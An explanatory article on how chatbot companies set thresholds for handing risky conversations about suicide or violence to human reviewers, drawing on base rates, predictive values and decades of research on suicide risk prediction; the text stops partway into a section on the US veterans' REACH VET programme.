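# Deciding when an AI system should hand a conversation to a human

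## What a handover is, and why rare dangers are hard to flag

People use chatbots for everyday tasks such as homework and recipes, but some also write to them about killing themselves or hurting someone else. Company staff usually don't read these conversations as they happen, so several companies have built ways to bring a person in. A *handover* is any step that brings a human into a conversation an AI system was handling, from a staff member reading the chat to a call to the police. The company must decide how much evidence of danger should trigger each step, and very few of its conversations are dangerous.

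### One message, several possible responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a note to go with a record collection they are giving to their brother, because "I won't need them after Friday". The message could come from someone who is emigrating, moving in with someone who owns the same records, or giving things away before a suicide attempt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says signs of risk are often subtle, scattered over many messages or hidden in everyday talk.

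The system could write the note. It could ask what happens on Friday, or show a crisis helpline number and let the user decide whether to call. A company can do all of this without employing anyone to read the chat. Other responses need a human. A trained reviewer could read the conversation, a counsellor could take it over live, or the company could alert a relative or call the police.

Companies already link several of these steps together. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance. When automatic monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that this contact may be notified. A small trained team then reads the conversation, and if the team shares the concern, the contact receives a brief notice without any chat text. For threats to other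 people, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which reviewers assess flagged accounts in context and the company notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts for parents who supervise their teenagers' Instagram accounts. Staff read each flagged chat before an alert goes to the parent. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about users of its chatbot. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, with more than 19,000 referrals in a year.

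In each of these schemes, a program first marks the conversation with a *flag*. The system acts when the score or level of evidence is above a *threshold*, which can differ between steps.

### Choosing what to detect

Setting a threshold requires first defining what the flag should detect. "In danger of suicide" could mean that the user will later die by suicide, will attempt it, intends to do so now, or has explicitly stated that intent. Each meaning has its own *base rate*, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that fit it.

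Base rates vary widely with the outcome and the group. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, used US rates of about 15 suicide deaths and 175 attempts per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150 per 100,000, make explicit statements that suggest suicidal planning or intent. The populations differ, but such statements in a week of chats appear to be about ten times as common as suicide deaths in a year. Among people whom a hospital has treated for self-harm, 1.6% die by suicide within 12 months and 16.3% harm themselves again, according to a review that Carter and Spittal cite in *Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018).

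A more common target is easier to detect. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, discuss predicting self-harm or suicidal thoughts instead of death. But they note that clinicians may not change what they do for an outcome they regard as less meaningful, and that most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Carter and Spittal report that, among psychiatric patients, about 1.4% of those with suicidal thoughts died by suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those without.

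A chatbot company has another reason to prefer flagging explicit statements, which is that staff can check those flags by reading the chat. It could hardly ever check a flag for later death, because it rarely learns what happens to a user. But under that definition, the message about the records counts as harmless whatever the user meant by it. Flagging intention would cover the message, but it would require interpretation, and experts interpret differently. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. They weren't rating whether a user was in danger, but that is probably no easier to judge.

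The company must also choose whether to count users or messages. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users in a week. Its estimate for single messages, including those with implicit signs, is 0.05%. False alarms accumulate when a system tests every message. Suppose a test wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and a user sends 200 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, about 18% of such users will set off at least one false alarm.

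### What a flag tells the reader

Take 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and a test that sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous conversations that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The 10 dangerous conversations it fails to flag are missed cases, and the 495 harmless ones it flags are false alarms.

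A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous. The share of flagged conversations that are dangerous is called the *positive predictive value* (PPV), or precision among engineers. Here it is 90 of 585, or 15%. The test catches 90% of dangerous conversations and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones, yet most of the conversations it flags are harmless, because there are so many harmless conversations that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the dangerous ones.

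The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a flag appears in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), so here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. It enters Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which is simplest in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, which converts back to 18 / (18 + 99), or 15%, as in the table. With the same test at other base rates, only the starting odds change:

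| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after | PPV | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 5.5 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 55.5 | 1.8% | 55.5 |

So a test's accuracy in a clinic, where perhaps one patient in ten is in danger, is a poor guide to how it would do on the general public. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, the invented test would flag 1,350 users in danger per million, along with almost 50,000 who are not. Counting flags would also greatly overstate the base rate, because the test would flag about 5% of all users. OpenAI acknowledges both that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a good deal and that a system that finds a useful share of the dangerous conversations will also flag some safe ones.

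Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that, from a starting probability of 1%, a test needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a probability of 10%, 33 to reach 25%, and 99 to reach even odds. Carter and Spittal mention a rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is likely to be clinically useful, but from a 1% start, a ratio of 10 leaves about nine in ten flags false. They also repeat Pokorny's 1983 calculation that where 0.5% of patients die by suicide, an instrument with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 33%. Real instruments do much worse. According to the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), even machine-learning models generally find fewer than half of the cases and have very low PPVs.

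High sensitivity alone doesn't make a flag informative. Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, tested a checklist called the Manchester Self-Harm Rule on hospital patients. It rated 16 of the 18 people who died by suicide within six months as moderate or high risk, a sensitivity of 89%. But it gave the same rating to about 89% of the other patients, a specificity of 11%. The likelihood ratio was 1.003, so a flag barely changed the estimated odds that a patient would die by suicide.

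### The threshold that the costs imply

A low PPV does not by itself make a handover wrong. That depends on what a handover achieves when the danger is real and what it damages when it is not. Call the good it does in a true case B and the harm it does in a false one C, measured in the same units, and let p be the probability that this conversation is dangerous. The expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The system should hand over when

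p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (B + C)

If a true handover does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, then B = 99C and p* = C/(100C), or 1%. At that threshold, a handover does more good than harm on average in every row of the table above, even the last, which has 55 false alarms for each true case. If B is only nine times C, the threshold rises to 10% and the last row falls below it.

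The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive prostate cancer exceeds 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Similarly, Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will have no real cause and that any alert is distressing for a parent to receive. It evidently puts B well above C, though its announcement contains no estimate of either. A needless police visit does more harm than a needless review of a chat, so sending the police calls for a higher threshold unless it also does much more good when the danger is real. Under an earlier policy,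 described in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI referred cases to the police when users posed an imminent threat to others, but not when the risk was self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Vickers and colleagues use this reasoning to score a whole test by its *net benefit*, which is the number of true cases it finds minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by C / B. For the 10,000 conversations above, with B = 99C, that is 90 − 495/99, or 85. The test is worth as much as one that found 85 dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms. Handing over all 10,000 would score 100 − 9,900/99, or zero, the same as handing over none. With a threshold of 20%, a false alarm weighs a quarter as much as a true case and the test scores about −34, so it would be better not to use it.

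A PPV is an average over a flagged group, but p* applies to each conversation. A flagged group with a PPV of 15% can include conversations with a probability of 0.5%, which the system should not hand over if the threshold is 1%. This is one reason why Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, want models to report a probability for each person instead of "high risk" or "low risk". The probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the people given a 2% risk should turn out to be cases. Engineers can also train a system on examples to decide when to pass a case to an expert (*learning to defer*), but they still have to specify how bad each kind of error is.

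Besides handing over or doing nothing, an AI system can gather more information. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor orders a test. A chatbot's simplest test is to ask a question. If the user with the records says they are flying to Lisbon on Friday, the odds of danger fall, although someone hiding a plan could give the same answer.

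A human reviewer is a more expensive test. Suppose reviewers forward 80% of the 90 true flags and 8% of the 495 false ones. Of the roughly 112 conversations they forward, 72 are dangerous, so the PPV rises from 15% to about 65%. That could be enough for a step with a much higher threshold, such as calling a relative. But the reviewers also miss 18 dangerous conversations, in addition to the 10 that the program never flagged, which brings the total missed to 28 in 100.

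### Whether the human can help

B is the good the handover does, which is usually less than the harm at risk. If the person who takes over can do nothing to help, B is zero, p* is 100%, and no level of risk justifies the handover. If the help is half as effective, B halves and the threshold in the first example rises from 1% to about 2%.

Ross and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled US primary care patients using real costs. They asked what PPV a prediction needed for acting on it to be worth the money, at no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. Follow-up telephone calls, which cost $96 per patient and cut suicide attempts by 17%, needed a PPV of 0.8% for attempts. A course of cognitive behavioural therapy cut attempts by 53% but cost $1,088, and needed 1.7%. When they assumed that the help worked half as well, the required values roughly doubled,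 to 1.6% and 3.4%. The threshold also depends on the outcome being predicted. For deaths rather than attempts, the calls needed a PPV of only 0.07%, since fewer than one attempt in ten is fatal.

Values this low are ordinary in medicine. Ross and colleagues note that US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%. Carter and Spittal, by contrast, suggest as a rule of thumb that a prediction should have a PPV above 80% before it is used to decide who receives an intervention. In the formula, an 80% threshold means that a false alarm does four times as much harm as a true one does good. That might suit a forced hospital admission, but it is hard to defend for a telephone call, and Carter and Spittal allow a lower figure where the help is cheap, effective and safe. Much of the remaining disagreement is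 about B. Carter and Spittal see little clear evidence that routine care after self-harm prevents later suicide, while Ross and colleagues rely on trials in which specific treatments reduced attempts. Most of those trials enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt. People flagged by a program may respond differently, and B is even less certain for chatbot users who never asked for help.

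### When there are too few people

The cost formula assumes a human is always free to take a conversation. Suppose the team behind the invented test can read 200 conversations and the program flags 585. Reading 200 flags at random would find about 31 of the dangerous conversations. Raising the threshold until only 200 flags remain works better. If the stricter setting flags 60 dangerous and 140 harmless conversations, the PPV doubles to 30%, and a company could report this as an improvement. But missed cases have risen from 10 to 40, and the net benefit at B = 99C has fallen from 85 to about 59. With enough staff to read all 585 flags, the lower threshold would be the better choice.

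Health systems set thresholds partly in this way. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (2023), a study of suicide prediction models, reports that health system leaders weigh capacity along with accuracy and how well the help works. It tests cut-offs such as the top 1% or 5% of risk scores, which fix the workload but not the level of risk at which a case is flagged. Hospital teams in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) compare settings by the number of alerts, and sometimes by the "number needed to alert", which is how many alerts staff must answer to find one true case. The roadmap gives 2 and 3 as example values, which correspond to PPVs of 50% and 33%. Reaching those PPVs from a 1% base rate would take likelihood ratios of 99 and about 50, respectively.

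Overload can also raise C. Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn of "alarm fatigue", in which staff who see mostly false alarms stop responding properly to any alarm. Part of the harm from each false alarm then falls on the next person who is really in danger.

More capacity lowers the threshold again, but adding it has a downside. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) worked through a hypothetical intensive care unit with only three free beds, a shortage that reduced the benefit of a prediction model. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered part of the lost benefit, but each false alarm then did more harm because it took a bed from surgery. A chatbot company that calls in extra reviewers on a busy night faces a similar tradeoff, and might reserve them for the conversations with the highest scores.

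## Predicting suicide among patients, from a 1983 study of veterans to machine learning

Psychiatrists have been trying for at least seventy years to predict which patients will die by suicide. They can check their predictions against death records, which a chatbot company can rarely do. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, Rosen (1954) identified the rarity of suicide as the main obstacle, and added that the same limits apply to predicting any other rare behaviour or event.

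### Pokorny's 4,800 veterans

Alex Pokorny put prediction to a long test at a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Pokorny took 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric wards and rated each patient on a wide range of scales, including most of those that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, give the outcome after five years:

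| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Not rated high risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The high-risk men were about four times as likely to die by suicide as the rest, but the rating had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 84%, for a likelihood ratio of 2.7. A high-risk rating raised the probability of suicide from a base rate of 1.4% to a PPV of 3.7%, with 26 false alarms for each death correctly flagged. Pokorny also tried single items, combined scores and discriminant functions, which are formulas that weight many measurements to separate two groups. Many items correlated with later suicide, but every method missed many of the deaths and flagged far too many other men to be workable.

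Pokorny worried less about the 37 missed cases than about the 773 false alarms. Some misses were inevitable, because patients sometimes hide their plans and their circumstances change over five years. Pokorny would have welcomed a test that found only half of the future suicides if it raised no false alarms. But the available tests would have labelled up to a quarter of all patients as future suicides, which Pokorny judged infeasible on cost-benefit grounds. By the cost formula, acting on the Houston rating is worthwhile if a true alarm does more than 26 times as much good as a false one does harm. That would be hard to argue if the response were a long stay on a locked ward, but easier if it were a few telephone calls.

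### A nearly perfect test

Pokorny then calculated how much a better test could help, using the example mentioned earlier of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) repeats the calculation for a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 patients a year. Among 100,000 patients, the test flags 495 of the 500 who will die by suicide. It also flags 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995 people. The PPV is therefore 495 / 1,490, or 33%.

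Nearly all further improvement in the PPV would have to come from higher specificity. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add five true positives and leave the PPV at about 33%. The test would need a specificity of 99.5% to reach a PPV of 50%, and about 99.9% to reach 80%. No known instrument comes close to these specificities while still finding most of the cases. Pokorny's more realistic version had 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which gives 250 true positives, 9,950 false positives and a PPV of about 2%.

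### Thirty years of scales and models

Carter and colleagues reviewed 70 studies since the 1960s that had tried to predict suicide or self-harm, with 128 evaluations of questionnaires, biological tests and statistically derived scales. The pooled positive predictive value (PPV) was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm, largely because self-harm is far more common. In the evaluations with the soundest methods, the PPV for self-harm was 16.1%. About 16% of people treated in a hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year, so for these patients a "high risk" label with that PPV adds little to knowing that they were in the hospital.

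The best result for suicide, a pooled PPV of 21%, came from a laboratory test that measures a by-product of serotonin in spinal fluid. But in the six small studies behind that figure, an average of 17% of the patients died by suicide, because the researchers had mostly chosen severely depressed inpatients and often followed them for years. Most of the 21% therefore reflects the high suicide rate among these patients. Among ordinary psychiatric inpatients, about 0.5% die by suicide in the year after discharge.

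Larger datasets and newer statistics did not remove the problem. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study in which Ronald Kessler and others applied machine learning to detailed US Army records of 53,769 soldiers discharged from military psychiatric hospitals. The 5% of soldiers whom the model ranked highest had a suicide risk 22 times that of the rest, a much stronger association than Pokorny found. Even so, only 1.3% of that group died by suicide within 12 months, and nearly half of the suicides occurred among the other 95%.

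Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 such models in 2019, all tested by their developers on data held back from training. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, quote the review's conclusion that the models classified people accurately overall, but that "their accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero". Both findings can be true because a model that labels everyone "will not die by suicide" is right more than 99% of the time in most populations.

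Corke and colleagues pooled 102 models, some going back to 1966. The average sensitivity was 44% and specificity 84%, almost the same as for Pokorny's ratings in Houston. The test was generous because they included only exploratory results, in which researchers test a model on the same data they used to build it. In the cohort studies, the PPV was 2.8%.

### What machine learning added

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, by Matthew Spittal, Gregory Carter and colleagues, provides the fullest recent evidence. It pools 53 studies published between 2015 and 2025, covering 35 million records and about 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Most are *cohort* studies, which follow a whole group of patients and count how many go on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The others are *case-control* studies, in which researchers select people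 who harmed themselves or died by suicide and choose others who did not for comparison.

| Outcome and design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

In the cohort studies of suicide, the models identified the same share of deaths as Pokorny's ratings while flagging 5% of the other patients instead of 16%. But many of the newer studies involved an easier task, because they cover general hospital patients or the general population, in which a history of psychiatric treatment already separates many future cases from everyone else. All of Pokorny's men were psychiatric inpatients. Spittal and colleagues judge the models no more accurate than the older scales and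 rate only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

They then calculated what a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they had found, would mean in different populations over one year:

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
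| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The 66% is for repeat self-harm, most of which is not fatal, and is probably too high even for that. It assumes that a model keeps a likelihood ratio of 10 among people who have all recently harmed themselves. But a previous attempt or episode of self-harm is the most common predictor in such models, and it can't distinguish between these patients because they all have it. Corke and colleagues found that models performed worse in this group. The statistically derived scales in Carter and colleagues' review had a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 in this group, for a PPV of 39%.

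Hospitals would most like to know who is in danger in the days or weeks after discharge, but the PPV is lower over a shorter period because the base rate is lower. About 6.5% of patients leaving a psychiatric ward harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. A likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the models achieved, would give a PPV of 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks.

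Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. The only combinations they consider accurate enough to be clinically useful have PPVs of about 78% or more, close to the 80% rule of thumb in Carter and Spittal's earlier article. A different threshold could change their conclusion but not their measurements.

### Why case-control studies inflate the PPV

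Some of the studies had originally reported far higher PPVs. In a case-control study, the researchers decide how many cases to include, and they often choose equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes the base rate in the study 50% regardless of the rate in the population. Suppose a model has the pooled case-control accuracy in the table above, 82% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Among 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, it flags 820 cases and 90 controls, for a PPV of 90%. Among 100,000 patients with a base rate of 2.1%, the average for self-harm in the cohort studies, it flags about 1,720 cases and 8,810 other people, for a PPV of 16%.

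One of the 53 studies, from Turkey, used blood counts to distinguish emergency patients who had attempted suicide from healthy volunteers. The patients made up 45% of the 218 participants, and the PPV was 83.5%. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 2.1%, the PPV would be about 12%.

Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the base rates from cohort studies to the case-control results, but they could not correct for the choice of comparison group. People who have just attempted suicide are easier to tell apart from healthy volunteers than from other distressed patients, and a clinic has to distinguish among distressed patients. This may help explain why sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in the case-control studies and only 46% in the cohorts. A test of a chatbot's crisis detector would have the same problem if half the messages were suicidal and the other half were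 requests for recipes.

### Moving the threshold

Most models produce a score, so a hospital can choose how many patients to flag. Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, show the trade-offs of each choice. They built a model from the Boston hospital records of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that roughly doubles the risk of a suicide attempt or death by suicide. They trained it on half the patients and tested it on the other half, which contained 52 people with recorded suicidal behaviour and 7,508 without. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

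| Specificity | Cases found (of 52) | False alarms | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12 | 375 | 3.1% | – |
| 90% | 19 | 751 | 2.5% | 54 |
| 80% | 33 | 1,502 | 2.1% | 54 |
| 48% | 47 | 3,914 | 1.2% | 172 |

Lowering the threshold so that specificity falls from 90% to 80% finds 14 more cases and raises 751 more false alarms, or about 54 for each extra case. Lowering it again, so that specificity falls to 48%, finds another 14 cases but raises another 2,412 false alarms, or about 172 for each extra case. If a true alarm does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, only the first change is worth making.

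At 48% specificity, the PPV of the whole flagged group is 1.2%, still above the 1% threshold that the 99-to-1 ratio implies. But only 0.6% of the 2,426 patients added by the last change are cases, slightly below the 0.7% in the test group as a whole. A hospital deciding whether to lower a threshold should look at the patients it would newly flag, not only at the whole flagged group.

With only 52 cases, the exact numbers could easily differ in another hospital. The timing also limits how useful the flags are. Barak-Corren and colleagues counted a patient as flagged if the score ever crossed the threshold, and at 90% specificity it did so on average 4.6 years before the suicidal behaviour, so early that a telephone call might achieve little.

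The design is also flawed because the records used by the model stopped just before the first event for patients with suicidal behaviour, but ran to the end for everyone else. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, criticise earlier models by Barak-Corren for the same flaw, since a doctor using such a model doesn't know when, or whether, an event will happen.

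### The case for using the models

A hospital that abandons risk scores still has to decide whom to admit, call back or send home, usually relying partly on someone's judgement of risk. Risk scores should therefore be compared with the predictions of unaided clinicians, which are poor. In *Suicide Risk Assessment*, Carter and Spittal cite a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions of repeat self-harm, which had a sensitivity of 31%, a PPV of 22% and a likelihood ratio of 1.67. Corke and colleagues compared methods by their odds ratios, the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the rest. The odds ratio was 4.7 for clinical judgement and 11.6 for machine learning. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the difference could be chance, so the models may well be better, but nobody has shown it conclusively.

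Effective treatment can also lower the PPV, because it prevents the predicted outcome in some patients who were correctly rated as high risk. Defenders could argue that this partly explains the low PPV. Carter and Spittal accept the logic but think the effect is small. They cite an estimate for repeat self-harm that assumed every patient took up the most effective treatment known. Without that treatment, the rate of repetition would have been only 1–2% higher, too little to account for the low PPV.

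Seyedsalehi, Fazel and colleagues make the fullest case for the models. They reviewed 167 models and used the C index to measure how well each one ranks people. The C index is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. When researchers tested models on new groups of patients, the median score was 0.81, similar to the scores of models that doctors use for heart and lung disease. The review concludes that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence.

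The C index does not depend on the base rate, however, so a model can have a good C index and a very low PPV. Five of the 167 models both ranked people well and gave reasonably accurate probabilities in new patients. Four of them come from a group led by Gregory Simon and predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a medical visit. In the original study of visits to mental health specialists, the 5% of visits with the highest scores preceded 48% of the suicides, and the PPV for suicide was 0.3%.

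Seyedsalehi and colleagues put more weight on calibration, which was assessed for only 15 of the 167 models. A common cause of poor calibration resembles the case-control problem. Developers often increase the share of cases in the training data to help a model learn a rare outcome. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model overestimates everyone's risk. A model by Colin Walsh and colleagues ranked patients by risk but gave extremely inaccurate probabilities in two outside tests. In one test, researchers improved the probabilities by adjusting them to the new patients, without building a new model. Even Simon's models for suicide death estimated two to four times the true risk for patients with the top 0.5% of scores, for whom a hospital would consider its most drastic measures.

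The poor quality of the research weakens the case for these models. Developers had published only 28 of the 167 models in a form that others could use, and other researchers had tested only 14 on new patients. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study at high risk of bias. They gave the same rating to all but two of the outside tests. Both exceptions tested OxMIS, a model that predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. Their favourable conclusion therefore applies to a handful of models, and they want those tested further before hospitals rely on them.

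A model's *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who don't go on to have the predicted outcome. Spittal and colleagues found an NPV of 99% for suicide, but with a base rate of 0.7%, a clinic that declared every patient safe would also be right 99% of the time. At the pooled accuracy, an unflagged patient's risk falls from 0.7% to about 0.4%. That might justify giving scarce appointments to others first, but it doesn't justify telling the patient they are safe. Carter and Spittal think low base rates also lead clinicians to misjudge their own skill. Of 1,000 patients treated in hospital for self-harm, about 17 die by suicide within a year, so a doctor who sends nearly all of them home will seem to have been right about almost every one.

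### Treating the flagged or treating everyone

Both sides agree that a low PPV can be acceptable if the response is cheap, effective and harmless, but they disagree about who should receive it. Nielssen and colleagues argue that if a treatment is good enough to give to flagged patients, most of whom are false alarms, it is hard to justify denying it to the other patients, who account for about half the deaths and are also at far higher risk than the general public. They would give every psychiatric patient the same precautions, such as safer wards, follow-up in the weeks after discharge and a safety plan. Defenders of the models reply that mental health services cannot give every treatment to every patient.

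By the cost formula, each side seems to be right about a different population. If the base rate is above the threshold for acting, the best policy is to treat everyone, unless a model can identify people whose risk is below that threshold. In Ross and colleagues' cost model, described earlier, cognitive behavioural therapy was worth its price once the risk of a suicide attempt passed 1.7%. About 16% of patients harm themselves again within a year of hospital treatment for self-harm. Not every such episode is a suicide attempt, but 16% is so far above 1.7% that a risk score is hardly needed to justify offering these patients therapy.

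In ordinary primary care, the yearly rate of suicide attempts is about 0.175%, which is too low to justify therapy or even telephone calls for everyone. A model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability among flagged patients to about 1.7%, well above the 0.8% that Ross and colleagues required for calls and about equal to what they required for therapy. Here the model makes an otherwise unaffordable programme worth considering. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the future cases would fall below the cut-off and still get no help, which is true, but without the model no patients would get the programme.

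In *Suicide prediction models* (2019), Kessler and colleagues concede that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good, but they think sensitivity and PPV are the wrong grounds for a final judgement. They want researchers to measure a tool's net benefit for a specific decision, such as whether to offer a particular treatment. They also favour screening in stages, in which a cheap first test selects the people who get a more careful one. Nobody can yet calculate the net benefit with confidence, because there is too little evidence on how well the treatments prevent suicide.

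### What guidelines advise

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) agrees with the critics and advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. As Spittal and colleagues summarise its 2022 guideline, a mental health professional should instead talk with each patient to build a relationship, understand why they harmed themselves and find out what help they need. The professional should then make sure the patient is offered that help, whatever their predicted risk. NHS England's suicide prevention guidance also advises against current risk tools. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE's evidence review on models included only two studies, and they want NICE to consider the newer results in its next revision of the guideline.

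American guidance on screening for suicide risk differs by setting. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force has not endorsed routine screening in primary care. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services ask all patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because suicide risk is much higher among patients in behavioural health services, and asking a patient about suicidal thoughts is different from computing a score that decides their treatment.

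The objection to scores is strongest where the response is coercive. According to *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, only about one in 500 patients rated high risk on the Columbia scale, one of the better interview tools, will die by suicide in the short term. For detaining all 500 to do more good than harm, the one justified detention would have to do more than 499 times as much good as each needless one does harm. Carter and colleagues add that it is unclear how well forced admission prevents suicide, and that it can seriously affect a patient's job, insurance and social standing.

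### From patient records to conversations

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users make explicit suicidal statements in a given week, which is close to the yearly rate of attempts in primary care and far below the rate of repeat self-harm among hospital patients. A chatbot company is therefore in the same position as a general practice, which can't treat everyone and has to select patients somehow. The company can show a helpline number to many people, but it can't have a person read every conversation.

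The accuracy measured in these studies may not carry over to chatbots. A typical model in the studies uses diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits to forecast an event weeks or years away. Someone using a chatbot may write that they have bought the pills and will take them tonight. No hospital record contains anything so direct or so recent. Recognising such a statement is also much easier than forecasting a death, so a system that only has to do that could reach a far higher PPV for stated intent than any of the 53 studies reached for suicide.

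Patients' answers to direct questions about suicide have been a weaker guide to later deaths than one might expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* argues that asking patients about suicidal ideas, plans and acts does not reduce the uncertainty much. Michigan Medicine's *Veteran suicide study suggests way to ID those at highest risk* reports on 269,374 detailed risk evaluations of US veterans, 144 of which were followed by a suicide within 30 days, or about one in 1,900. Veterans who reported current suicidal thoughts or plans were among the most likely to die, but the base rate was so low that even a large increase in risk would leave most of them alive a month later.

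A chatbot also usually lacks access to the diagnoses and past admissions that the hospital models use. The user may be writing a story, asking for a friend or, like some of Pokorny's patients, hiding a plan. To find out whether conversations predict suicide better than records do, researchers would have to link chats to later attempts and deaths, as hospitals already do with patient records.

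## Acting on a suicide risk score: the US veterans' programme and trials in clinics

Accuracy figures measure how well a flag identifies people in danger, but not whether those people end up safer. That depends on what staff do in response and whether the response works. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare flagged people who got the response with similar people who did not. The largest comparison of this kind comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces.

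### One patient in a thousand

The VA's programme, REACH VET, began in 2017. Every month a statistical model scores the records of everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years. Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) lists some of its 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, prescriptions and diagnoses such as depression. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* says the score covers the next 30 days. At each VA facility, the model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, or about 6,700 veterans a month nationwide.

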